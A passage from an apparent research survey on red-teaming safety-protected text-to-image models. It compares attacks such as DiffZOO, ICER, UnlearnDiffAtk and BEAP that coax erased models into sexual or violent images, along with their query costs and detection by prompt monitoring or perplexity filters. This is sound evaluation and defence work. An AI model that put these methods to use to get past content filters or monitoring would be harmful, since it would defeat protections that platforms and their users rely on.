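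The paper also illustrates a common failure of reinforcement learning. A language model trained only to maximize the classifiers' scores soon settled on a few nearly identical high-scoring prompts, because nothing in its training rewarded variety. It scored 0.07 on the paper's measure of varied wording, compared with 0.71 for GenBreak, and the filter caught almost everything it produced. Wang and colleagues added rewards for variety to prevent this.

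A search can also learn from scores without training any model. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to propose prompts and another to judge the results. The search keeps an average score for each word it has tried and makes words with high averages more likely in later prompts. It runs within a fixed number of queries.

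Gemma 3 4B is both the judge that guides the search and one of the three models used to measure success. The test of success is therefore only partly independent of the judge, although Ma and colleagues describe it as independent. The measured success rate depends heavily on the model used. For FLIRT, an earlier attack, the rate on a Flux model was 49% with Gemma, 41% with LLaVA Guard and under 1% with Google's SafeSearch.

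### Estimating a gradient from scores

Zeroth-order optimization estimates a slope by measuring the loss at two nearby points. For one number $v_i$ and a small change $h$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} \approx \frac{L(v_i+h)-L(v_i-h)}{2h}$$

If the loss is 0.52 after a number rises by 0.1 and 0.48 after it falls by 0.1, the estimated slope is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. Estimating the whole gradient this way takes two queries for every number, so one step of the attack on a 512 × 512 colour picture would take about 1.6 million queries.

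Another method uses fewer queries by changing all the numbers at once, in random directions. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks software that reads text from scanned documents, measures the loss on both sides of the current point for each of $q$ directions. Each step takes $2q$ queries regardless of the picture's size, so 20 directions take 40 queries.

The saving makes the estimate noisier, since 20 directions give little information about 786,432 separate slopes, so the attacker may need more steps. *ZIP* (2025), which tunes prompts for models that classify pictures, found on 11 data sets that zeroth-order tuning worked less well as the number of tuned values grew.

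Reinforcement learning and zeroth-order optimization turn out to be closely related. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, start from the common estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L(v+h\,u_k)-L(v)}{h}\,u_k$$

where each $u_k$ is a random direction drawn from a normal distribution. Now imagine a policy that draws points $x_k = v + h\,u_k$ around the current point $v$. For a normal distribution, the gradient of $\ln\pi(x_k)$ with respect to $v$ is $(x_k-v)/h^2$, which equals $u_k/h$. Putting this into the policy-gradient formula, with the loss in place of the reward and $L(v)$ as the baseline, gives exactly the estimate above.

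The equivalence lets attackers use techniques from one field in the other. Qiu and colleagues replace the single measurement $L(v)$ with the average of recent scores, a steadier baseline, and reuse earlier queries in each new estimate. Both changes reduce noise without extra queries. Qiu and colleagues report faster progress on several tasks, including a black-box adversarial attack.

Their formula assumes that both measurements in a difference share the same random draw. For an image generator, this would mean using the same seed. Otherwise part of the difference comes from the seed, and dividing by a small $h$ magnifies that part.

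### How DiffZOO applies this to prompts

Prompts contain no continuous numbers to adjust, so DiffZOO creates some. For each word in the prompt, it stores the probability of replacing that word and weights for 20 substitutes suggested by BERT. It then draws prompts at random using these probabilities and weights.

For "a small dog beside a bicycle", the probability of replacing "small" might be 0.5, with "little" and "young" among the substitutes. DiffZOO tests whether substitutes improve the pictures' scores by changing this probability slightly in both directions and comparing the losses. If they do, the search should raise the probability.

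Dang and colleagues take 12 such differences, repeat the procedure 16 times and average the results. They then update the probabilities and draw new candidate prompts, for up to five rounds.

The size of the change is a problem. The paper gives it as 0.00001 multiplied by a random number from a standard normal distribution, so it is usually around 0.00001. DiffZOO measures the loss on prompts drawn at random, in which a word is either replaced or not. A change this small might be reasonable if the loss were instead a smooth function that always returned the same value for the same input.

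Suppose the loss averages 0.8 when "small" stays and 0.6 when a substitute replaces it. The average loss at replacement probability $z$ is then $0.8 - 0.2z$, and the true slope is −0.2. Moving $z$ from 0.49999 to 0.50001 lowers the average loss by 0.000004. A single pair of prompts, drawn independently, gives one of these results:

| Prompt drawn at 0.50001 | Prompt drawn at 0.49999 | Chance | Difference in loss | Estimated slope |
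|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | "small" | 25% | −0.2 | −10,000 |
| Both the same | Both the same | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| "small" | Substitute | 25% | +0.2 | +10,000 |

The estimates average −0.2 in the long run because the first row is very slightly more likely than the last, but their standard deviation is about 7,000. Averaging 192 of them (12 × 16) reduces this to about 510, still 2,500 times the slope the attacker is trying to measure. Making the noise as small as the slope would take more than a billion pairs.

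Using the same random draw for both prompts doesn't help at this scale, because the prompts would differ only if the draw fell between 0.49999 and 0.50001, which happens about once in 50,000 pairs. In 192 pairs, there is a 99.6% chance that the prompts never differ. If they never differ and the picture's seed is also fixed, the estimated slope is exactly zero.

A much larger change would work better. With a change of 0.1 instead of 0.00001, 192 independent pairs give an estimate with noise of about 0.05, small enough to detect a slope of −0.2. Larger changes usually increase the approximation error. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), which applies the method to a language model's prompt embeddings, gives an error that grows in proportion to the size of the change. DiffZOO's replacement probabilities avoid this error because the average loss is linear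 in each one.

The policy gradient would be simpler still, because the attacker knows exactly how each replacement probability affects the chance of drawing a given prompt and need not estimate it. At $z = 0.5$, the slope of the log-probability is +2 when the substitute appears and −2 when "small" stays. With a baseline of 0.7, the first case gives (0.6 − 0.7) × 2 = −0.2 and the second gives (0.8 − 0.7) × −2 = −0.2, so either picture alone gives the correct gradient. Real estimates would still vary with the seed and the other words in the prompt, but the attacker would not divide that variation by 0.00002.

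If DiffZOO's code does what the paper describes, the probabilities should wander almost at random, because the search would be following mostly noise. The update rule, Adam, rescales each slope by its recent size, so the probabilities wouldn't jump to extreme values and the search would look normal. With the published learning rate, a slope of 500 and a slope of 0.2 would both move a probability by about 0.05 in the first round.

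### Comparison with random replacement

The results for DiffZOO-Lite, which runs without guidance, show how much the gradient estimates add. Dang and colleagues used 100 prompts for each of two kinds of content on the six protected versions of Stable Diffusion. They also ran 20 prompts for each kind on openly available models that stood in for two hosted services, because query limits and refusals made larger tests on the services impractical.

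| Test | Unchanged prompts | Random replacement | DiffZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, six protected models | 21.3% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| Violent content, six protected models | 5.7% | 80.2% | 93.3% |
| Sexual content, Stability AI model | – | 70% | 55% |
| Sexual content, DALL·E 2 version | – | 60% | 65% |
| Violent content, Stability AI model | – | 95% | 70% |
| Violent content, DALL·E 2 version | – | 90% | 85% |

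On the protected models, random replacement achieved 77% of DiffZOO's improvement over unchanged prompts for sexual content and 85% for violent content. On the stand-ins for hosted services, random replacement did better than DiffZOO in three of four tests. Over the 80 prompts in those tests, it succeeded 63 times and DiffZOO 55 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

DiffZOO's lead over DiffZOO-Lite on the protected models is harder to dismiss, because it was ahead in all 12 comparisons, on every model and for both kinds of content. So the full version probably does something useful, even though the calculation above suggests that its gradient estimate is mostly noise. One possible explanation is that the code uses a larger change than the paper says. Another is that the two versions may replace different numbers of words, since DiffZOO-Lite draws fresh probabilities in every round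 while DiffZOO adjusts the old ones.

The paper's headline claim also depends on the random replacement baseline. The abstract says DiffZOO's average success rate is 8.5% higher than that of previous work, and the version Dang and colleagues published in April 2025 repeats the figure. The main text says the comparison is with Ring-A-Bell on sexual content. But DiffZOO's lead there is 9.7 percentage points, or 15.7 using the paper's incorrect average for Ring-A-Bell. Its lead over random replacement is exactly 8.5 points.

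The two versions also used different numbers of queries. Each can test 48 candidate prompts, but the full version of DiffZOO also generates pictures to estimate its gradients, at least 192 pairs per round under the published settings. These apparently don't count towards the query limit. Random replacement could have used those extra queries to test more candidates. The full version took 14 to 18 times as long to run.

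Doubling the number of attempts might have closed the gap. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each attempt, going from 48 attempts to 96 would raise the rate for sexual content from 49.8% to 74.8%. Some prompts are harder than others, so the real increase would be smaller, but 8.5 points would be enough to match DiffZOO. A claim that guidance helps an attack should therefore be based on the attack beating random search with an equal number of queries, including those used to estimate gradients or train a policy.

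Random tokens achieved about two-thirds of UnlearnDiffAtk's improvement on one model, but random characters had hardly any of QF-Attack's effect. GenBreak's main comparison doesn't include random search or its language model before reinforcement learning.

Comparisons between methods also depend on the query budget. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reconstruct a prompt from a picture, with budgets of 50 to 200 queries for that stage. Results hardly improved after about 100 queries for pictures with simple descriptions, but a larger budget continued to help for prompts with elaborate style instructions. A method that leads at 50 queries could therefore lose its lead by 200, at least on easy prompts.

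The most direct recent comparison of reinforcement learning with repeated sampling is about training an image generator, not attacking one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses 398 harmless prompts to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had trained further with automatic rewards. Overall, the best of 16 pictures from the original model, chosen by a vision-language model, was 9.3 percentage points behind a single picture from the trained version.

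The gap came mostly from prompts that asked for objects in particular positions, such as one object to the left of another. For the other four-fifths of prompts, the best of 16 pictures from the original model was about as good as one picture from the trained model. A person looking through up to three of the original model's pictures found a correct one as often as the trained model's single picture was correct. For the position prompts, people found a correct picture among eight of the original model's attempts only 52% of the time, while a single picture from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original had failed in 128 attempts, and the original solved only half of those even with 1,024 attempts.

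## What an attack costs

To test whether a model can still produce an erased painting style, UnlearnDiffAtk needs the model's weights and more than half an hour per prompt on a professional graphics card. DiffZOO doesn't need the weights, but it can use nearly 2,000 generated images per prompt, which a commercial service would charge for. Which attack is cheaper depends on prices, query limits and several costs that published comparisons leave out.

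### Seven kinds of cost

| Cost | Who bears it | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | White-box attackers, and grey-box attackers for a single component | Withhold them (after release, nothing) |
| Memory | Mainly white-box attackers, for gradients through the denoiser | Little, though larger models need more |
| Computing time | Everyone, though some black-box attackers only run a small scoring model | Erase concepts more thoroughly, so that searches take longer |
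| Paid queries | Black-box attackers | Charge more, limit queries, reveal less in each reply |
| Detection or a closed account | Anyone who uses a hosted service | Monitor prompts and link accounts |
| Expertise | Everyone, but least where working code is public | Keep successful prompts private |
| One-off training | Anyone who trains a prompt generator | Update the model, so that attackers have to train again |

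Anyone can download the weights of Stable Diffusion for free, but outsiders cannot buy the weights of a closed model at a listed price. A developer can restrict access to weights only until it releases them, because copies remain in circulation afterwards.

Memory use depends on the model as well as the attack. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks using an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card with 48 GB of memory. P4D used 18.5 GB and UnlearnDiffAtk 13.8 GB on protected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but both ran out of memory on FLUX. Jiang and colleagues did run both attacks on FLUX, so better hardware or memory-saving software can remove this obstacle.

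In a later paper, Chin, who also led the work on P4D, introduces ICER, a black-box attack. A language model rewrites each prompt, using earlier successful rewrites as examples. ICER needs no gradients, and it fit on the same card with FLUX, using 39 GB. On Stable Diffusion, however, it used 20.5 GB, more than either white-box attack, presumably because the language model takes up much of the memory.

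The expertise an attack requires is harder to measure. Chin and colleagues ran most of the rival attacks with the original researchers' code and default settings, which takes much less skill than inventing an attack. Adapting that code to a model with a different text encoder or architecture takes more skill than running it unchanged, but later attackers can skip that work once someone has published the adapted version.

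### What counts as a query

To show that ICER had no unfair advantage, Chin and colleagues estimated how many queries each attack makes per prompt. Their counts measure quite different things:

| Attack | Published count | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 60 | Checks of the prompt, one every 50 updates | 3,000 gradient steps |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 50 | Checks, one after each sampled denoising step | 2,000 gradient steps |
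| SneakyPrompt | Up to 60 | Prompts sent to the victim | Runs of a local encoder |
| Ring-A-Bell | About 450,200 | Candidates in the genetic search | Nothing sent to the victim |
| ICER | At most 30 | Rewritten prompts | Extra pictures per prompt and runs of the language model |

Ring-A-Bell's figure comes from its genetic algorithm, which starts with 200 prompts and produces 150 new ones in each of 3,000 rounds. The algorithm scores them with a text encoder on the attacker's computer. If a query means an input submitted to the attacked model, Ring-A-Bell makes no queries until its search ends. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes an exact count difficult.

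The white-box counts, by contrast, leave out much of the computation, because both attacks run the denoiser and compute gradients between checks. UnlearnDiffAtk takes 40 gradient steps at each of 50 sampled denoising steps, and its "50 queries" include none of those 2,000 gradient steps.

A fairer unit for computing is one run of the denoiser. Chin and colleagues generated pictures in 25 steps, and guidance runs the denoiser twice per step, so one picture takes 50 runs. On that basis, and with one picture per check, the totals are:

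- P4D: 9,000 runs (two denoisers at each of 3,000 gradient steps, plus 60 pictures).
- UnlearnDiffAtk: 4,500 runs (2,000 gradient steps, plus 50 pictures).
- ICER: up to 4,500 runs (30 prompts with three pictures each).
- SneakyPrompt: up to 3,000 runs (60 pictures).
- Ring-A-Bell: none during the search.

P4D and SneakyPrompt have the same published count, but P4D runs the denoiser three times as often, not counting its backward passes. ICER's published count is well below UnlearnDiffAtk's, but both have the same maximum number of denoiser runs.

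When a service charges per image, the cost of an attack should be measured in images rather than denoiser runs. An attacker would pay for up to 60 images with SneakyPrompt and 90 with ICER. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have no price per image because their searches can't run on a hosted service.

### Running times

Zhang and colleagues timed P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk on a single A6000 GPU and reported the average time per prompt across all the erased models in each test. The last column is the simple average of UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates, calculated from their results.

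| Test | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of prohibited content | 26.29 minutes | 34.70 minutes | 82% |
| Four objects | 31.32 minutes | 43.65 minutes | 71% |
| Van Gogh's style | 38.87 minutes | 50.79 minutes | 65% |

The tests with lower success rates took longer, probably because both attacks check their prompts at intervals and can stop at the first success, while a failed search has to run to its limit. If so, an average time applies only to models about as easy to attack as those in the test, and a well-protected model takes longer to attack.

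Times also vary between papers. Chin and colleagues used the same type of card but report only 15–20 minutes per prompt for UnlearnDiffAtk and 18–21 for P4D. They halved the number of denoising steps per picture, which may explain part of the difference. For black-box attacks, they report 8–12 minutes for SneakyPrompt and 6–8 for ICER.

Dang and colleagues report much longer times. In their test on sexual content, QF-Attack took an average of 0.3 hours, random replacement 2.2, Ring-A-Bell 24.2 and DiffZOO 40.3. They don't name the hardware or say how many prompts each average covers.

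Each entry almost certainly covers all 100 test prompts against one protected model. Random replacement took 2.2 hours and generates at most 48 pictures per prompt. If that time covered a single prompt, each picture would take nearly three minutes, which is far too slow for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Spread over 100 prompts, it comes to at least 1.65 seconds per picture, which is plausible. This works out at 11 seconds per prompt for QF-Attack, 1.3 minutes for random replacement, 14.5 minutes for Ring-A-Bell and 24 minutes for DiffZOO.

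Even with the same number of prompts, the entries aren't fully comparable. Ring-A-Bell searches without using the victim model, so Dang and colleagues could use one set of prompts against all six protected models, whereas DiffZOO has to search again for each model. Ring-A-Bell's search would still take about 24 hours for all six, while DiffZOO's would take about 242.

SneakyPrompt's running time varies widely between measurements, so a single figure can be misleading. The same table lists 0.6 hours, or 22 seconds per prompt, while Chin and colleagues measured 8–12 minutes per prompt. Different hardware, stopping rules or numbers of pictures per attempt could all contribute to the gap.

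### An audit of 50 prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to use 50 prompts to test whether a model has lost a painting style. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues reported, UnlearnDiffAtk would take 50 × 38.87 minutes, or 32.4 GPU-hours, and P4D would take 42.3 GPU-hours.

Those totals are probably too low for a model that resists attack as well as ESD does, because the times are averages over four erasure methods and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded least often against ESD, at 32%. Fitting a straight line through the first and last rows of the timing table gives about 86 minutes for a failed search and about 13 for a successful one. At those rates, 50 prompts against ESD would take roughly 52 GPU-hours.

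Under its settings, for each prompt it attacks, DiffZOO generates one image for each of 48 candidate prompts and 192 pairs of images in each of five rounds. That is at most 48 + 5 × 384 = 1,968 images per attacked prompt, or 98,400 for the audit.

This assumes that DiffZOO changes all its probabilities and weights together when it estimates a gradient. If it changed them one at a time, a ten-word prompt with 20 substitutes per word would need about 400,000 images. Dang and colleagues report 40.3 hours for all 100 prompts. At 1.65 seconds or more per image, that is enough time for at most 88,000 images in total, which supports the lower figure.

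GPU and image prices change often, so it helps to start with their ratio. Let $g$ be the price of a GPU-hour and $q$ the price of an image. UnlearnDiffAtk costs $32.4g$ and DiffZOO at most $98{,}400q$, and the two are equal when

$$\frac{g}{q} = \frac{98{,}400}{32.4} \approx 3{,}040$$

If DiffZOO uses its full budget, it is cheaper only when a GPU-hour costs more than about 3,040 images. For illustration, assume that a GPU-hour costs $1 and an image 4 cents. UnlearnDiffAtk then costs about $32. The table compares this with four searches that don't use gradients:

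| Search | Images for 50 prompts | Cost at 4 cents per image | GPU-hour price at which UnlearnDiffAtk costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffZOO, at most | 98,400 | $3,936 | $121 |
| ICER, at most | 4,500 | $180 | $5.56 |
| Random replacement, at most | 2,400 | $96 | $2.96 |
| A search averaging ten images per prompt | 500 | $20 | $0.62 |

At these prices, the ranking reverses at about 16 images per prompt. Black-box searches can need few queries. SneakyPrompt averaged fewer than ten against Stable Diffusion's original filter, though getting past a filter is a different task from recovering an erased style.

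DiffZOO stops when it succeeds, so the actual cost would be lower than the maximum. But each failed prompt uses its full image budget. If 42% of the prompts failed, as in DiffZOO's test on sexual content, those 21 prompts alone would use 41,328 images and cost about $1,650.

Most of DiffZOO's cost is the price of hosted images, which an outsider has to pay because they don't have the weights. An auditor with the weights could generate all 98,400 images on their own machine in 45 hours, at 1.65 seconds each, for $45. This is little more than UnlearnDiffAtk costs.

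The total also doesn't show how many erasure failures an audit finds. In Chin and colleagues' comparison on ESD, ICER recovered Van Gogh's style for 58% of the prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk for 32%. With 50 prompts, that is 29 successes at up to $6.20 each for ICER and 16 at about $2 each for UnlearnDiffAtk. ICER gets several attempts at each prompt, and a success in any of three pictures counts.

An auditor can save compute by trying the plain prompts first, which takes only one generated picture per prompt. Against unified concept editing, 62% of the 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style worked without any attack. Running UnlearnDiffAtk on the remaining 19 would take about 12 GPU-hours at the average speed. Against ESD, this saves almost nothing, because only one plain prompt in 50 works.

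Some attacks also require paying for a commercial language model, which a price per image leaves out. Chin and colleagues spent $140 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to run APGP, a black-box attack that uses these models to write prompts and score pictures. That is about 21 cents per prompt if the money covered one pass over both of their test sets, 682 prompts in all, and less if it also covered all four protected models in the comparison.

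### Paying once

Some costs arise only once, however many prompts the attacker tests. If the one-off cost is $F$ and each prompt adds $v$, the average cost per prompt over $n$ prompts is $F/n + v$. Spreading the one-off cost over many prompts is called amortisation.

*AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write test prompts. The one-time training took 13.5 hours, after which a whole test set took 41 seconds. UnlearnDiffAtk took 33 hours for the same set of 200 prompts, or about ten minutes per prompt, so training the model saves time overall after about 82 prompts. For an audit of 50 prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk would be quicker.

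ICER's count of at most 30 queries per prompt comes from an experiment in which 466 prompts shared one growing collection of successful examples. For roughly the first 140 rounds, ICER did worse on sexual content than a version that always used the same examples. An attacker with a single prompt would start without that collection, so the published average probably understates how many queries they would need.

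In one pass over the test prompts against ESD, ICER succeeded on 24% with its collection from earlier attacks and 15% without it. Chin and colleagues conclude that tests in which every attack starts from scratch may greatly overestimate a model's robustness.

Reusing finished prompts takes even less effort. Chin and colleagues took 128 prompts that had worked on four protected models and tried them on two commercial services. With no further search, the prompts worked 36% of the time on DALL·E 3 and 41% on Midjourney. Yang and colleagues note that reuse requires fewer queries, which also lowers the risk of detection. But a prompt may stop working when the service uses a new random seed.

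Attackers who can reuse successful prompts therefore have less searching to do. Chin and colleagues published ICER's code but share the prompts it found only on request, for research, so everyone else must still run a new search. UnlearnDiffAtk prompts transfer poorly to SDXL-Turbo, which suggests that developers can also make old prompts less useful by changing the model.

Owners who perturb photographs also benefit from reuse, because exact copies keep the perturbation without further computation. But each new photograph needs its own search for a perturbation.

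### Query limits

Suppose a service allows 100 images per account per day. If each method used its maximum number of images, the 50-prompt audit would take 984 days with DiffZOO and 24 days with random replacement. A search averaging ten images per prompt would take five days. An attacker who had already computed the prompts on another model could test all 50 in one day. A daily limit therefore slows inefficient searches far more than efficient ones, and hardly affects transfer attacks.

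Computing time doesn't have this restriction. An auditor can rent 50 graphics cards and run one prompt on each. All the searches then finish in about the time the slowest one takes, and they use the same number of GPU-hours as running them one after another. An attacker could get the same effect on a hosted service by opening several accounts, but only if the service failed to link them.

When Chin and colleagues let ICER write one candidate per turn, it succeeded on 27% of prompts against SLD-MAX, a protected version of Stable Diffusion. With five candidates per turn, it succeeded on 57%. Five independent candidates with a 27% chance each would have reached 79%, so later candidates were less productive than the first.

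ICER's success rate kept rising with more turns, with no sharp cut-off. Against ESD, it reached 49% after 2,000 turns and 61% when the attack ran until 300 turns in a row had produced nothing new. Against AdvUnlearn, the strongest defence in the comparison, it rose from 18% to 27%. The searches that Mansi and colleagues tested were also still improving when their budget ran out. A model that resists an attack with a small budget may therefore still fail against the same attack with a larger one.

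Limits can also hinder auditors, and were one reason Dang and colleagues ran only a small test on hosted services instead of a full one.

A developer can also make each query less informative. With Stable Diffusion's output filter on, ICER's success rate on an otherwise unprotected model fell from 84% to 73%. Chin and colleagues think this is because a blocked request returns no picture to score, so the attacker uses up a query and learns very little. UnlearnDiffAtk's rate fell further, from 90% to 57%. Its objective doesn't account for the filter, so it may settle on prompts whose pictures the filter then blocks.

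### Monitoring for related queries

A service could also compare the prompts an account sends. DiffZOO may send well over a thousand variations of one sentence, and SneakyPrompt replaces only a few words. If the service stored a text vector for each recent prompt, it could flag accounts with unusually many close matches. An attacker who sends a finished prompt once would leave no such pattern.

It is uncertain how well such monitoring works in practice. Yang and colleagues mention the risk of detection, but they count queries without measuring how often a service notices them. The running times and image totals above also leave out what an attacker loses when a service closes an account. A threshold low enough to catch a ten-query search would probably also flag some ordinary users, who often send many versions of a prompt while trying to get a picture right.

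Better evidence shows that the text of a single prompt can reveal an attack. Chin and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a sequence of words is less predictable. The original test prompts averaged about 3,000, compared with 10,800 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 38,000 for the version of P4D that writes a whole new prompt, and 70,000 for Ring-A-Bell. A perplexity filter could therefore block many of these attacks' prompts without looking at any other query. ICER's rewritten prompts averaged 820, so the same filter would be more likely to block an ordinary user's prompt than one of ICER's.

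## What white-box and black-box results prove about a model

If an attack succeeds on 5% of prompts, the model may be hard to attack or the attack may be weak. Developers and users want to know how often any attacker could make the model fail. People often infer this from a test result by arguing either that only black-box tests matter or that white-box tests set an upper limit on the risk.

### The argument for black-box tests

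1. Most people use image models through hosted services that keep the weights private.
2. An attack that needs the weights can't run on a hosted service.
3. Results from such attacks therefore don't matter in practice.

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls the assumptions behind earlier attacks on erased models unrealistic, because the attacks either need access to the model's components or produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch.

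The weights of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney are private, but those of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev are public. Private weights can also leak. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran their experiments on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased, which an attacker could download and search using gradients.

The second premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an attacker can compute a perturbation on one model and use it on another. The MIRAGE perturbations were computed on open surrogate models, yet they made three commercial editors refuse most edits. A closed model may also share a text encoder with an open one, which gives the attacker access to part of the closed model.

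The argument correctly identifies a weakness in many white-box tests, which attack the denoiser and ignore the filters around it. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) compares attacks on a system protected by GuardT2I, a prompt filter. For violent content, SneakyPrompt succeeded 44% of the time using only queries. MMA-Diffusion, which the paper classes as white-box, succeeded 15% of the time. Two versions of P4D succeeded 5% and 0% of the time. P4D's objective doesn't account for the filter, so its low success rates are little evidence of how well the denoiser resists attack.

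### The argument for white-box tests

1. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including submitting prompts and looking at the pictures.
2. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as successful as the best black-box attack with the same budget.
3. A white-box test that finds a low success rate therefore shows that black-box attackers will do no better.

The first two steps are sound. Write $S(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$, and $W$ and $B$ for the sets of attacks that white-box and black-box attackers can run within the budget. Every attack in $B$ is also in $W$, so

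$$\max_{a \in W} S(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in B} S(a)$$

But a test measures $S(a_0)$ for only one attack $a_0$ in $W$. That rate is at most the left side and can be far below the right side. A white-box test therefore gives a lower limit on what a white-box attacker can achieve, but it doesn't give an upper limit on what any attacker can achieve.

In BEAP, for example, an attack by Komaei Koma and colleagues, the attacker knows which concept the developer erased and can submit up to 100 prompts for each original prompt. The attacker sees only the generated images and has no access to any part of the model, but can use a separate language model, text encoder and image classifiers. On 200 prompts for sexual content, BEAP succeeded 97.8% of the time on average across five erasure methods, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which had access to the model's weights.

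BEAP used 32 images per prompt on average, including failed searches. One classifier guided the search and a different one evaluated the results, so the high success rate probably isn't just a result of the search exploiting errors in the classifier that guided it. Someone with the weights could also run BEAP, so the best white-box attack on these models must succeed at least 97.8% of the time on average.

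UnlearnDiffAtk and BEAP differ in more than their access to the model, so this comparison doesn't show that using gradients weakens an attack. UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens to a prompt and tries to lower the denoising error on one target image, whereas BEAP can rewrite the whole prompt and scores finished images. A fairer test of access would give both attacks the same freedom to rewrite the prompt.

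Combining attacks gives a better estimate of the worst case than choosing one. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD for 16 of 50 prompts, and P4D for 15. An attacker who tried both would recover it for anywhere from 16 prompts (32%), if P4D's 15 were all among UnlearnDiffAtk's 16, to 31 (62%), if none were. Separate success rates don't show this overlap, so a paper should also report the share of prompts on which at least one attack worked.

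Even a perfect worst-case test wouldn't show how robust a model is in general. If a model fails on one typo in a million, a patient attacker could find the failure, but ordinary users will hardly ever see it. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about finding adversarial examples, and proposes estimating how robust a model is to random perturbations.

### How a defence can make gradients useless

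A gradient attack can also fail because the defence has made the gradient uninformative. Researchers call this gradient masking. Inputs that make the model fail still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

Suppose a defence rounds every number in the text vectors to the nearest tenth before passing them to the denoiser, so 0.37 becomes 0.4. The attacker's loss is 0.8 when the number rounds to 0.4 and 0.3 when it rounds to 0.5. Raising 0.37 to 0.38 doesn't change the loss, because both round to 0.4. The slope is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent leaves the number at 0.37.

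Random search doesn't have this problem. If it changes the number by up to 0.2 in either direction, it has a 25% chance of landing between 0.45 and 0.55, where the number rounds to 0.5. In ten tries, it has a 94% chance of finding the lower loss. An attacker who knows about the rounding can also adapt the gradient attack by ignoring the rounding when computing slopes but keeping it when measuring the loss.

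*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which defences cause this problem:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with the rounding above.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence changes the network or the input at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, often because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

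Diffusion models can cause the last two problems even without a defence, because they start from random noise and run the denoiser many times. A weak gradient therefore isn't evidence that a developer has hidden anything.

Gradient masking misled many researchers working on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all described as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks designed around the masking defeated six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the access and limits set in each defence's paper.

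### Checks for a weak attack

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several patterns that a sound test should show. A gradient attack should beat one that doesn't use gradients. More iterations should produce more successes. An attack computed on the defended model should beat one transferred from a similar model. If any of these patterns is missing, the gradients may be masked.

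These checks can't prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to a common set of five. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and notes that researchers may be unable to tell whether it is present, because the attack that would reveal it may not exist yet.

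*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* shows one of these warning signs in erased diffusion models. Its method, Adaptive Noise Sampling, is meant to make erasure hold for more starting noises. The table gives success rates before and after the researchers added Adaptive Noise Sampling to four methods for erasing sexual content. Ring-A-Bell serves as the transfer test because it computes its prompts without the erased model.

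| Erasure method | Ring-A-Bell, before | Ring-A-Bell, after | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | UnlearnDiffAtk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Receler | 1.4% | 0.4% | 19.1% | 11.9% |
| ESD | 45.7% | 35.6% | 76.4% | 23.3% |
| EAP | 53.1% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 15.6% |

Against EAP, Ring-A-Bell did better than the white-box attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, both with and without Adaptive Noise Sampling. Against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk did better without Adaptive Noise Sampling and Ring-A-Bell did better with it, because it cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by 70% but Ring-A-Bell's by only 22%. Judging by the white-box results alone would therefore greatly overstate how much safer Adaptive Noise Sampling made ESD.

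Masked gradients are only one possible explanation. Ring-A-Bell's rates come from 4,000 images made with 20 seeds, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk normally fixes one seed per prompt. The attacks also use different prompts, and Ring-A-Bell's often contain the concept's own words. Starting UnlearnDiffAtk from Ring-A-Bell's prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If it then succeeded much more often, the problem would be its usual starting point.

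### Several kinds of guidance

Using several kinds of guidance makes it less likely that one poor search will decide the result. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painting styles. As well as plain prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk, they used:

- Textual inversion, which learns an embedding for the concept. The embedding need not match any real token.
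- A noise probe, which adds extra noise at each denoising step, repeats the process several times, and keeps the picture that best matches the concept's name according to CLIP.
- Completion, in which the intact model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest.

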